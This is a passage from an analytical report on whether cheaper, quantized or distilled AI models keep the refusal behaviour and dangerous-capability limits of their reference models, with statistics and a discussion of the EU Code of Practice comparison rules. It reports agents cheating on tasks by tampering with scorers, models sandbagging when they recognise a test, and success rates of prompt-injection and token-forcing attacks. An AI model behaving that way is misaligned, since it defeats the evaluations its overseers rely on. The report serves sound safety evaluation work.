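*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) also used 210 harmless prompts that resemble attempts to trick a model. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused more of these than the original did, while the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B refused fewer. A buyer therefore can't tell from the compression method whether a model will refuse more or fewer harmless prompts.

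### Whether compressed models still refuse harmful requests

The evidence on harmful requests is just as mixed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed only the models' working memory (the cache) and tested refusals on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. The counts below are calculated from the percentages it reports, which are refusal rates and the share of refusals that turned into compliance after compression.

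| Model and cache precision | Refusals before | Refusals after | Newly answered | Newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 233 | 234 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 bits | 209 | 208 | 11 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, 4 bits | 120 | 123 | 19 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 114 | 107 | 23 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits | 209 | 245 | 25 | 61 |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | 166 | 105 | 94 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2 bits | 233 | 43 | 214 | 24 |

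The results for Gemma 2 at 4 bits are good evidence that compression can leave refusal behaviour intact. The paired 95% interval for the change in the model's refusal rate runs from −0.7 to +1.4 percentage points, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 3% in harmful answers. At 2 bits the model stopped refusing almost entirely, so the result applies only to 4-bit precision.

Mistral's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points at 4 bits, but the model answered a fifth of the requests it had previously refused. Newly refused requests offset most of these, so the total amount of harmful help hardly changed. The interval for the change in refusal rate, from −6.0 to +1.6 points, includes losses that many teams would find unacceptable. New failures also matter when a team has built filters around the incumbent's known weaknesses, because the candidate's weaknesses are partly different.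 At 3 bits, Llama refused many more requests overall but answered 25 that it had refused before. The team should read the newly answered requests to see whether they are more serious than the newly refused ones.

A test with ordinary prompts can miss a weakness that an attacker would find. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* forced the first few tokens of each answer, which can push a model past the point where it would normally refuse. With no forced tokens, the full-precision Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with harmful requests, and compression increased compliance by an amount that was statistically significant but small in absolute terms. The increase was clear with two forced tokens. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the full-precision version with zero, two or eight forced tokens. The study also reworded harmful requests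 to disguise them and found no sign that this changed the effect of compression.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused harmful medical requests at three levels of precision. Two of the five refused substantially less often when compressed to 4 bits. Differences between models were larger than any effect of compression, with refusal rates at full precision ranging from 10.2% to 74.9%. Meditron-7B and BioMistral-7B, which had medical training but no training to follow instructions, refused least often. A hospital could therefore lose more safety by replacing a general assistant with a cheap medical model than by compressing the assistant it already has.

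*Silent Alarm* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from earlier work: compression usually weakened safety, but moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved it. One reviewed study found that 4-bit models could keep much of their quality while considerable vulnerabilities remained. A quality test would miss those vulnerabilities. None of the models in these experiments is close to the best of late 2026, and it is still unknown whether larger models lose less safety.

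### Distilled models

Whether a distilled model appears less safe depends heavily on which model it is compared with. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1 by training existing smaller models on R1's outputs. The distilled models scored 2.17% lower than the original smaller models on accuracy in recognising risky content, and 1.29% and 4.93% lower on two measures of refusal.

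Those losses look small, but a buyer who replaces R1 with a distilled copy needs a comparison with R1. The paper gives average scores for the six distilled models and for all seven R1 models. If both are simple averages and the seventh model is the full R1, subtracting the six models' total from the seven models' total gives the full R1's scores.

| | Recognising risky content | First refusal measure | Second refusal measure |
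|---|---|---|---|
| Full R1 (calculated) | 71.4% | 67.6% | 67.2% |
| Distilled models | 74.0% | 59.4% | 50.7% |
| Distilled models after extra safety training | 83.1% | 66.9% | 65.9% |

On this calculation, the distilled models recognised risky content at least as well as R1 but scored 8 and 17 points lower on refusals. Extra safety training brought the distilled models nearly to R1's original level. By the same calculation, the full R1 scored about 81% and 79% after that training, so a gap of roughly 13 points remained between it and the distilled models.

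*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In a version of Llama 8B distilled from R1, the first sentence of the written reasoning sometimes determined whether the model would refuse. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, refusal developed more gradually. The paper suggests that a distilled model may learn the form of deliberation without its full function, because it imitates a larger model's reasoning instead of discovering its own strategies. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, a slightly different opening could reverse a refusal, which is another reason to sample several answers per prompt.

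### Cheating on tasks

Gray Swan's reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, it uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
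| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A buyer who moved from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper Flash line, would see almost eight times as much cheating. The two models belong to different generations, and the Gemini 4 models all scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, so changes in training may explain much of the gap. The comparison therefore does not show that making a model cheaper causes it to cheat. For the buyer's decision, the cause matters less than the size of the increase, which exceeds any reasonable margin.

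Astra and Sol come from the same generation and have similar cheating rates, but the test is too small to show that Sol cheats no more than twice as often as Astra. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the relative uncertainty is probably at least as large for models that cheat less. Adding new scenarios would reduce this uncertainty more than repeating the same 25.

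A low rate of cheating also does not imply resistance to manipulation. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, although they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. On the same test, attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded at least once in 15 attempts 94.3% of the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 17% per attempt would produce that figure.

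### One standard or two

The case for a common standard is that the same non-inferiority test works for both quality and conduct, with a stricter margin where failures do more harm. A common standard also makes it harder for a vendor to test quality carefully but rely on a finding of "no significant difference" for safety.

Pricing the failures, however, leads to impractical limits. If the candidate saves 4 cents per request and a serious failure costs $10,000, the savings cover an increase of only four serious failures per million requests. To show that the candidate's failure rate is below that, a team would need to run about 750,000 prompts without a serious failure. The price is also hard to agree on when the victim is neither the buyer nor a user, such as someone who loses money to a fraud that a model helped to write.

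A separate standard for behavior can add rules that a quality test does not need. One is an absolute limit on the failure rate, because a candidate can be no worse than an unsafe incumbent and still be unsafe. The limit also guards against gradual increases. If two successive replacements each raise the failure rate by 40%, each satisfies a ratio limit of 1.5, but together they nearly double the original rate. Google DeepMind uses an absolute limit for child safety, where Gemini 3.7 Flash had to meet launch thresholds set by expert teams and also be compared with earlier models. Another rule is that better performance on tasks may not offset more harmful answers.

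The main objection to a separate standard is that strict rules can keep a worse model in service. Haiku 4.5 might fail a comparison with Haiku 3.5 on single harmful requests, but rejecting it would leave users with Haiku 3.5, which failed far more often in long conversations and refused many more harmless questions.

It is better to use the same statistical method but set separate limits for conduct. For failures that users meet by accident, such as invented sources, a margin based on cost is usually enough. For failures that people deliberately try to cause, the team should combine a ratio limit with an absolute one, test the critical categories separately and allow for repeated attempts. If the team cannot collect enough failures to test the ratio, it can publish its upper bound on the failure rate and restrict the candidate to uses where that rate would be tolerable. These limits apply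 to how a model responds to requests for harmful help. They don't cover how useful that help would be to someone who gets past the refusals, which is a question about capability and needs different evidence.

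## Relying on another model's dangerous-capability results

Someone who gets past a model's refusals can obtain only as much harmful help as the model is able to give. Developers therefore test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer network or fixing a failed virology experiment. They may skip most of these tests for a cheaper model because a stronger model has already been through them. They then have to rule out that the candidate is more capable of harm than the reference model, which was already tested, whereas a buyer who cares about quality has to rule out that the candidate is much worse than the incumbent.

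### The non-superiority test

Let d be the candidate's success rate on a set of dangerous tasks minus the reference model's, and let Δ be the margin, which is now the largest acceptable excess. A non-superiority test starts from the null hypothesis that d ≥ Δ, meaning that the candidate is more capable by at least the margin. The developer rejects this hypothesis only if the upper end of the confidence interval for d is below Δ.

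Suppose both models attempt 200 tasks. Only the reference model succeeds on 22 and only the candidate on 18, so the discordance rate is 20% and the candidate scores 2 pp lower. The standard error is √(0.20/200), or 3.16 pp, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is

−2 + 1.645 × 3.16 = +3.2 pp.

The candidate scored lower but could still be 3 pp more capable, so it fails the test at a margin of 2 pp.

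The required number of tasks is p_d (z_α + z_β)² / (Δ − d)², the non-inferiority formula with the sign of d reversed. The table assumes 20% discordance (p_d), a margin (Δ) of 2 percentage points, a 5% error rate and 80% power.

| True difference | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,090 |
| −2 pp | 770 |
| −5 pp | 250 |
| −10 pp | 90 |

A small test is enough for a candidate that is far weaker than the reference model, but not for one that is nearly its equal. Biology tests are often small. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes sets of 350, 156 and 108 questions. If the two models disagreed on 20% of the questions and had identical scores, the upper bounds on the candidate's advantage would be +3.9, +5.9 and +7.1 pp.

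A sensible margin depends on how far the reference model scored below the level that the developer considers dangerous. If that level is 50% and the reference model scored 30%, a candidate that scores 5 pp higher is still well below it. If the reference model scored 48%, even 2 pp is too much, and the developer should test the candidate directly against the 50% level.

### When the EU accepts a comparison

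The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

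The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lets a provider do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk. Four risks are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A safe reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. Older models can therefore qualify without that assessment. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code presumes that providers know enough about their own models. It presumes the same for another company's model only if the provider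 has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. In practice, this rules out most comparisons with a competitor's closed model.

The candidate then has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the candidate to cause the harm.
2. The candidate's scores on relevant, light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
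3. The provider knows of no difference between the models, for example in architecture or safety measures, that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

If the candidate qualifies, the provider need not have outside experts evaluate it before release, give independent evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its risk report. If the candidate qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates otherwise required for its most capable models. The provider must still send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison and assess the candidate's risks, although it can reuse earlier work that remains appropriate. The exemptions therefore mainly remove outside checks, which leaves the public more dependent on the provider's own comparison.

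The Act still covers a model after it is compressed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a distilled or quantized model's computing total must include the computing that went into the original. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the most advanced capabilities, which places it under a stricter regime. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may try to leave that regime by arguing that its model lacks such capabilities, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument.

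### "Negligible" and "sufficiently wide"

The Code gives no number for the "negligible margin of error". If the phrase referred to sampling error, a provider could pass more easily by testing on fewer tasks. If the two models' results differ on 20% of tasks, the one-sided 95% margin of error would allow a candidate to score 5 pp above the reference model on 200 tasks, but only 1.6 pp above it on 2,000. "Negligible" makes more sense as a limit on how far the candidate can score above the reference model, like Δ.

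Samwald and colleagues also require the provider to allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This margin works in the other direction, because greater uncertainty means that the candidate has to score lower. A non-superiority test can satisfy both requirements. The provider sets a small Δ and requires the upper confidence bound on the score difference (candidate minus reference) to lie below it. With 200 tasks, 20% discordance and a Δ of 2 pp, the candidate would have to score more than 3.2 pp below the reference model. The Code does not mention such a test, but comparing raw scores would be unreliable. A candidate that is truly 2 pp more capable would score no higher than the reference model in more than a quarter of 200-task tests. Conversely, a candidate that is truly 2 pp weaker on each of ten independent 200-task benchmarks would score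 higher on at least one of them more than 90% of the time, and so fail the second condition.

### Whether accepted models can become references

If a model accepted by comparison could serve as the next reference model, small increases in capability could add up over successive releases, as small losses of quality do in creep. The Code does not address this directly, but it requires the full assessment for a reference model released after the Code's publication. It also describes models accepted by comparison as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. The better reading is that a model that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed it and cannot be a reference. A provider could reply that the Code allows providers to reuse earlier results, so an assessment that draws on them is still complete.

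If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the skipped parts for every model that relied on it. A chain of references would make this much harder, because one failure at the start could undermine every later comparison.

The 2026 guidance does not seem to settle the question. The AI Office published another FAQ that year, and the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* lists its topics, including computing thresholds, modified models and incident reports, but not the comparison rules. In July, the Office discussed with signatories how evidence from real-world use could supplement pre-release tests, according to the CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such evidence would be especially valuable for models released without outside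 testing. The answer now has legal consequences, because the European Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce providers' duties, including with fines.

### What developers rely on

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relies on results from a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro. Pro had not reached any critical capability level, the company's term for a danger threshold in its safety framework. Because Flash was less capable than Pro, the company judged that Flash was unlikely to reach one either. The card contains no dangerous-capability scores for Flash, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound.

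The assumption that the cheaper model is weaker has less support in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). The company relied on dangerous-capability results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it called its most generally capable model. But Flash scored higher than 3.1 Pro on 10 of the 13 benchmark results that the model card gives for both, including coding and computer use, which are relevant to cyberattacks. Google DeepMind writes, without giving figures, that its assessments found no material increase in dangerous capabilities. It ran additional cyber tests because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold, and found that Flash remained below the critical level.

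By September 2026, Google DeepMind was relying on an older model's test results to clear a newer one. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) uses Gemini 3.7 Flash as the reference model. The new model builds on 3.7 Flash and improves on it in software engineering and other agentic work. The company had tested 3.7 Flash directly, so only one comparison separates the new model from a tested one. As before, the paper reports no meaningful new dangerous capabilities and gives no scores.

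Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4 to decide whether to release Haiku under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), as it had Sonnet 4, or under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It ran only automated tests, with no human trials, expert red-teaming or government testing. Haiku scored clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of five biology evaluations but did better on parts of the other two. Haiku would probably not qualify by comparison with Sonnet 4 under the Code's second condition, which covers every relevant score. Anthropic instead considered the results together and judged that they ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections.

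Anthropic's test of autonomous software engineering shows that a model's results can place it below a fixed threshold even when a comparison with another model is inconclusive. Haiku solved 36.6% of 45 hard problems, and Sonnet 4 solved 36.7% of 42. If the models had disagreed on 20% of 45 shared problems, the upper bound on Haiku's advantage would be about 11 percentage points. But the upper bound on Haiku's own success rate is about 48%, which is below the 50% threshold.

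For GPT-5, OpenAI relied on results in the riskier direction, applying those from the ordinary setting to a potentially more capable one. This "Pro" setting runs the same thinking model with more computation for each answer. OpenAI considered the ordinary setting's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro and did not rerun those tests, which mostly concerned conduct such as refusals. It did test Pro separately for biology, because the model was already near the company's "High" threshold. The separate test was warranted because even a small gain in capability could have mattered.

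A developer can also apply a stronger model's risk classification to a cheaper one. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats the lower-cost Terra and Luna as High capability in cybersecurity and biology, like the flagship Sol, and adapts the safeguards to each model. If this overestimates the smaller models, they get some unnecessary safeguards, whereas mistakenly clearing a dangerous model could leave it with too few.

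A comparison with a stronger model can miss changes in risk, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, illustrates. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier set by its Opus- and Mythos-class models, but tested its risks anyway. It judged the risk from misalignment very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. A month later, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and reported that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties.

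### When the candidate's score is too low

A vendor benefits when its candidate does badly in a non-superiority test, whereas in a quality test it wants the candidate to do well. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out what a model can do, can lower the candidate's score. Suppose that with good tools and prompts the candidate could solve 36% of the tasks and the reference model 30%. The vendor spends months on eliciting the reference model's capabilities and measures 29%, then spends an afternoon on the candidate's and measures 24%. The candidate appears 5 percentage points weaker although it is 6 points stronger.

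Refusals can also hide a capability. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-5's thinking model for OpenAI on biology tasks for agents, the normal version refused every prompt. A "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, scored 0.975 out of 1 on one of those tasks. But on a set of questions about human pathogens, the helpful-only version scored lower than the normal one, 42.9% to 53.7%. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic tested several versions, some helpful-only, and reported results from the one that scored highest on most tests.

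Detecting a capability that shows up only occasionally takes many attempts. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at one simulated network attack when the company first tested it, but succeeded once in 30 attempts during the later GPT-5 tests. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all 16 of the original attempts.

According to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound, but that bound covers only the settings users can choose. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound because further training or better tools could bring out more capability. Samwald and colleagues require providers to elicit capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse the model. This requirement also applies to the light-weight benchmarks in a comparison.

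A model might also sandbag, meaning that it underperforms on purpose when it recognises a test. If the candidate does this, its score understates its capability. If the reference model did it during its own assessment, the comparison is harder for the candidate to pass, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety because the original clearance was unsound. The Code requires providers to minimise this risk and mentions fine-tuning as one way to elicit capabilities.

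### Saturated tests and specialised skills

A ceiling effect can hide an increase in capability as well as a loss. If the reference model solves 98% of a test, no candidate can exceed it by more than 2 percentage points. Anthropic used a test with five criteria to measure whether models could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 both got full marks on three criteria, so only the other two could show a difference. Haiku 4.5 scored higher on each of those two.

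A generally weaker model can be better at one dangerous skill, even on tests where scores are still well below the maximum. The table gives examples from the developers' own results.

| Cheaper model and comparison | Where the cheaper model did worse | Where it did better |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Second virology design task: 0.17 against 0.58 | First virology design task: 0.76 against 0.60 |
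| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult academic questions: 40.2% against 44.4% | Command-line tasks: 76.2% against 70.3% |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini and GPT-5 thinking | Factual questions without web access: 22% against 55% | One simulated network attack: 2 of 30 attempts against 0 of 30 |

The network-attack result in the last row is weak evidence on its own, because two equally capable models would split two successes this way about a quarter of the time. But when OpenAI gave the models hints, thinking-mini solved that scenario consistently and became the first model to solve a harder one. OpenAI suggests that the larger model did worse because it typically stopped sooner. Neither model reached OpenAI's High threshold for cyber risk. Still, anyone who inferred the smaller model's cyber skills from the larger model's results would have underestimated them.

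A model can also be less dangerous than its general benchmark scores suggest. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that the model matches Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price but is weaker at cyber offence and biology, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Because general benchmarks can mislead in either direction, a developer needs scores on the dangerous tasks themselves.

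### Open release

Whether a clearance carries over to a cheaper model also depends on why the reference model was cleared. Gemini 3 Pro reached no danger threshold, so a model that is truly less capable should not reach one either, however the developer releases it. OpenAI released GPT-5's thinking model with special safeguards because it treated the model's biological capability as High. A cheaper model with almost the same capability would be acceptable on that basis only if it had equally strong safeguards.

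Publishing a model's parameters removes many of those safeguards. Anyone can then train the model to stop refusing requests or to perform better at a particular task, and the developer can no longer filter requests or suspend accounts. The Code requires the provider to consider such differences in safety measures, and Samwald and colleagues list release strategy among the sources of risk. Their six-month remedy is also weaker for an open model. If the reference model turns out to be dangerous, the provider can complete the missing tests, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

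### Comparing models at equal cost

A low price can make a weaker model more useful to an attacker. Suppose the expensive model succeeds at a dangerous task in 20% of attempts and the candidate in only 5%, but the candidate costs a twentieth as much. For the price of one attempt with the expensive model, a user can make 20 with the candidate. If the attempts are independent and the user can check which one succeeded, the chance of at least one success is

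1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The candidate appears 15 percentage points less capable when each model gets one attempt, but at equal cost it is 44 points more likely to succeed. The next table gives the success rate per attempt that a cheaper model needs to match one attempt by the expensive model.

| Price relative to the expensive model | Success rate per attempt that matches 20% |
|---|---|
| One half | 10.6% |
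| One fifth | 4.4% |
| One twentieth | 1.1% |
| One hundredth | 0.2% |

A developer would need about 270 independent attempts, all of them failures, to show that a candidate at a twentieth of the price has a success rate below 1.1%.

However, attempts on the same task are often not independent, as with repeated harmful requests. If the candidate succeeds half the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, 20 attempts only raise its chance of success on a randomly chosen task from 5% to 10%.

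Checking an attempt can also cost more than making it. A program can check immediately whether an attack on a test server worked, but testing a biological protocol may take weeks in a laboratory. Suppose each check costs as much as one attempt by the expensive model. The budget for 20 attempts and checks with the candidate could instead pay for ten with the expensive model. At least one of those ten would succeed 89% of the time, compared with 64% for the candidate's 20. Equal-cost comparisons therefore matter more for cyberattacks than for most biological work.

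Developers already allow repeated attempts in cyber tests. Anthropic counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 30 attempts. By that measure, Haiku 4.5 solved 15 of 32 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 22. OpenAI estimates the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which is 65% for a model that succeeds twice in 30. But both companies generally give each model the same number of attempts, so their results do not reflect differences in price. A model that costs a third as much should get 90 attempts when the expensive one gets 30.

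An attacker with plenty of money can use the strongest model many times. Price matters more when an attacker has little to spend or wants to attack thousands of targets. The Code lists scalability, including fast and parallel operation, among the sources of risk, so a provider has good reason to consider price under the third condition.

### Whether every small model needs a full assessment

Full assessments take time and scarce experts. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Some tests also need specialists for comparison. For example, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set the human baseline for one biology test. Companies also release cheaper models often. OpenAI launched the three GPT-5.6 models together, and Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, from October, as a "faster, lower-cost complement" to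 Opus 5.5.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, says the Code's comparison rules are meant to keep effort on the frontier. Campos gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If it shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little extra to do for them. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter make a similar argument in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They want the duties to cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, and cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If each one needed a full assessment, the most dangerous models might get less attention.

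This is a good reason to skip human trials and expert red-teaming for a clearly weaker model, but not to skip automated tests. Anthropic's work on Haiku 4.5 shows that a developer can run these tests on a small model and publish the scores. If the candidate's true score is 10 pp below the reference model's, about 90 tasks will usually be enough to show that it is not 2 pp or more above. The developer can reserve the full assessment for candidates whose upper bound exceeds the margin on any relevant test, with equal effort at elicitation and a budget that reflects the lower price. It should also fully assess a candidate that is close to a danger threshold, or one that it plans to release openly when the reference model's clearance depended on safeguards.
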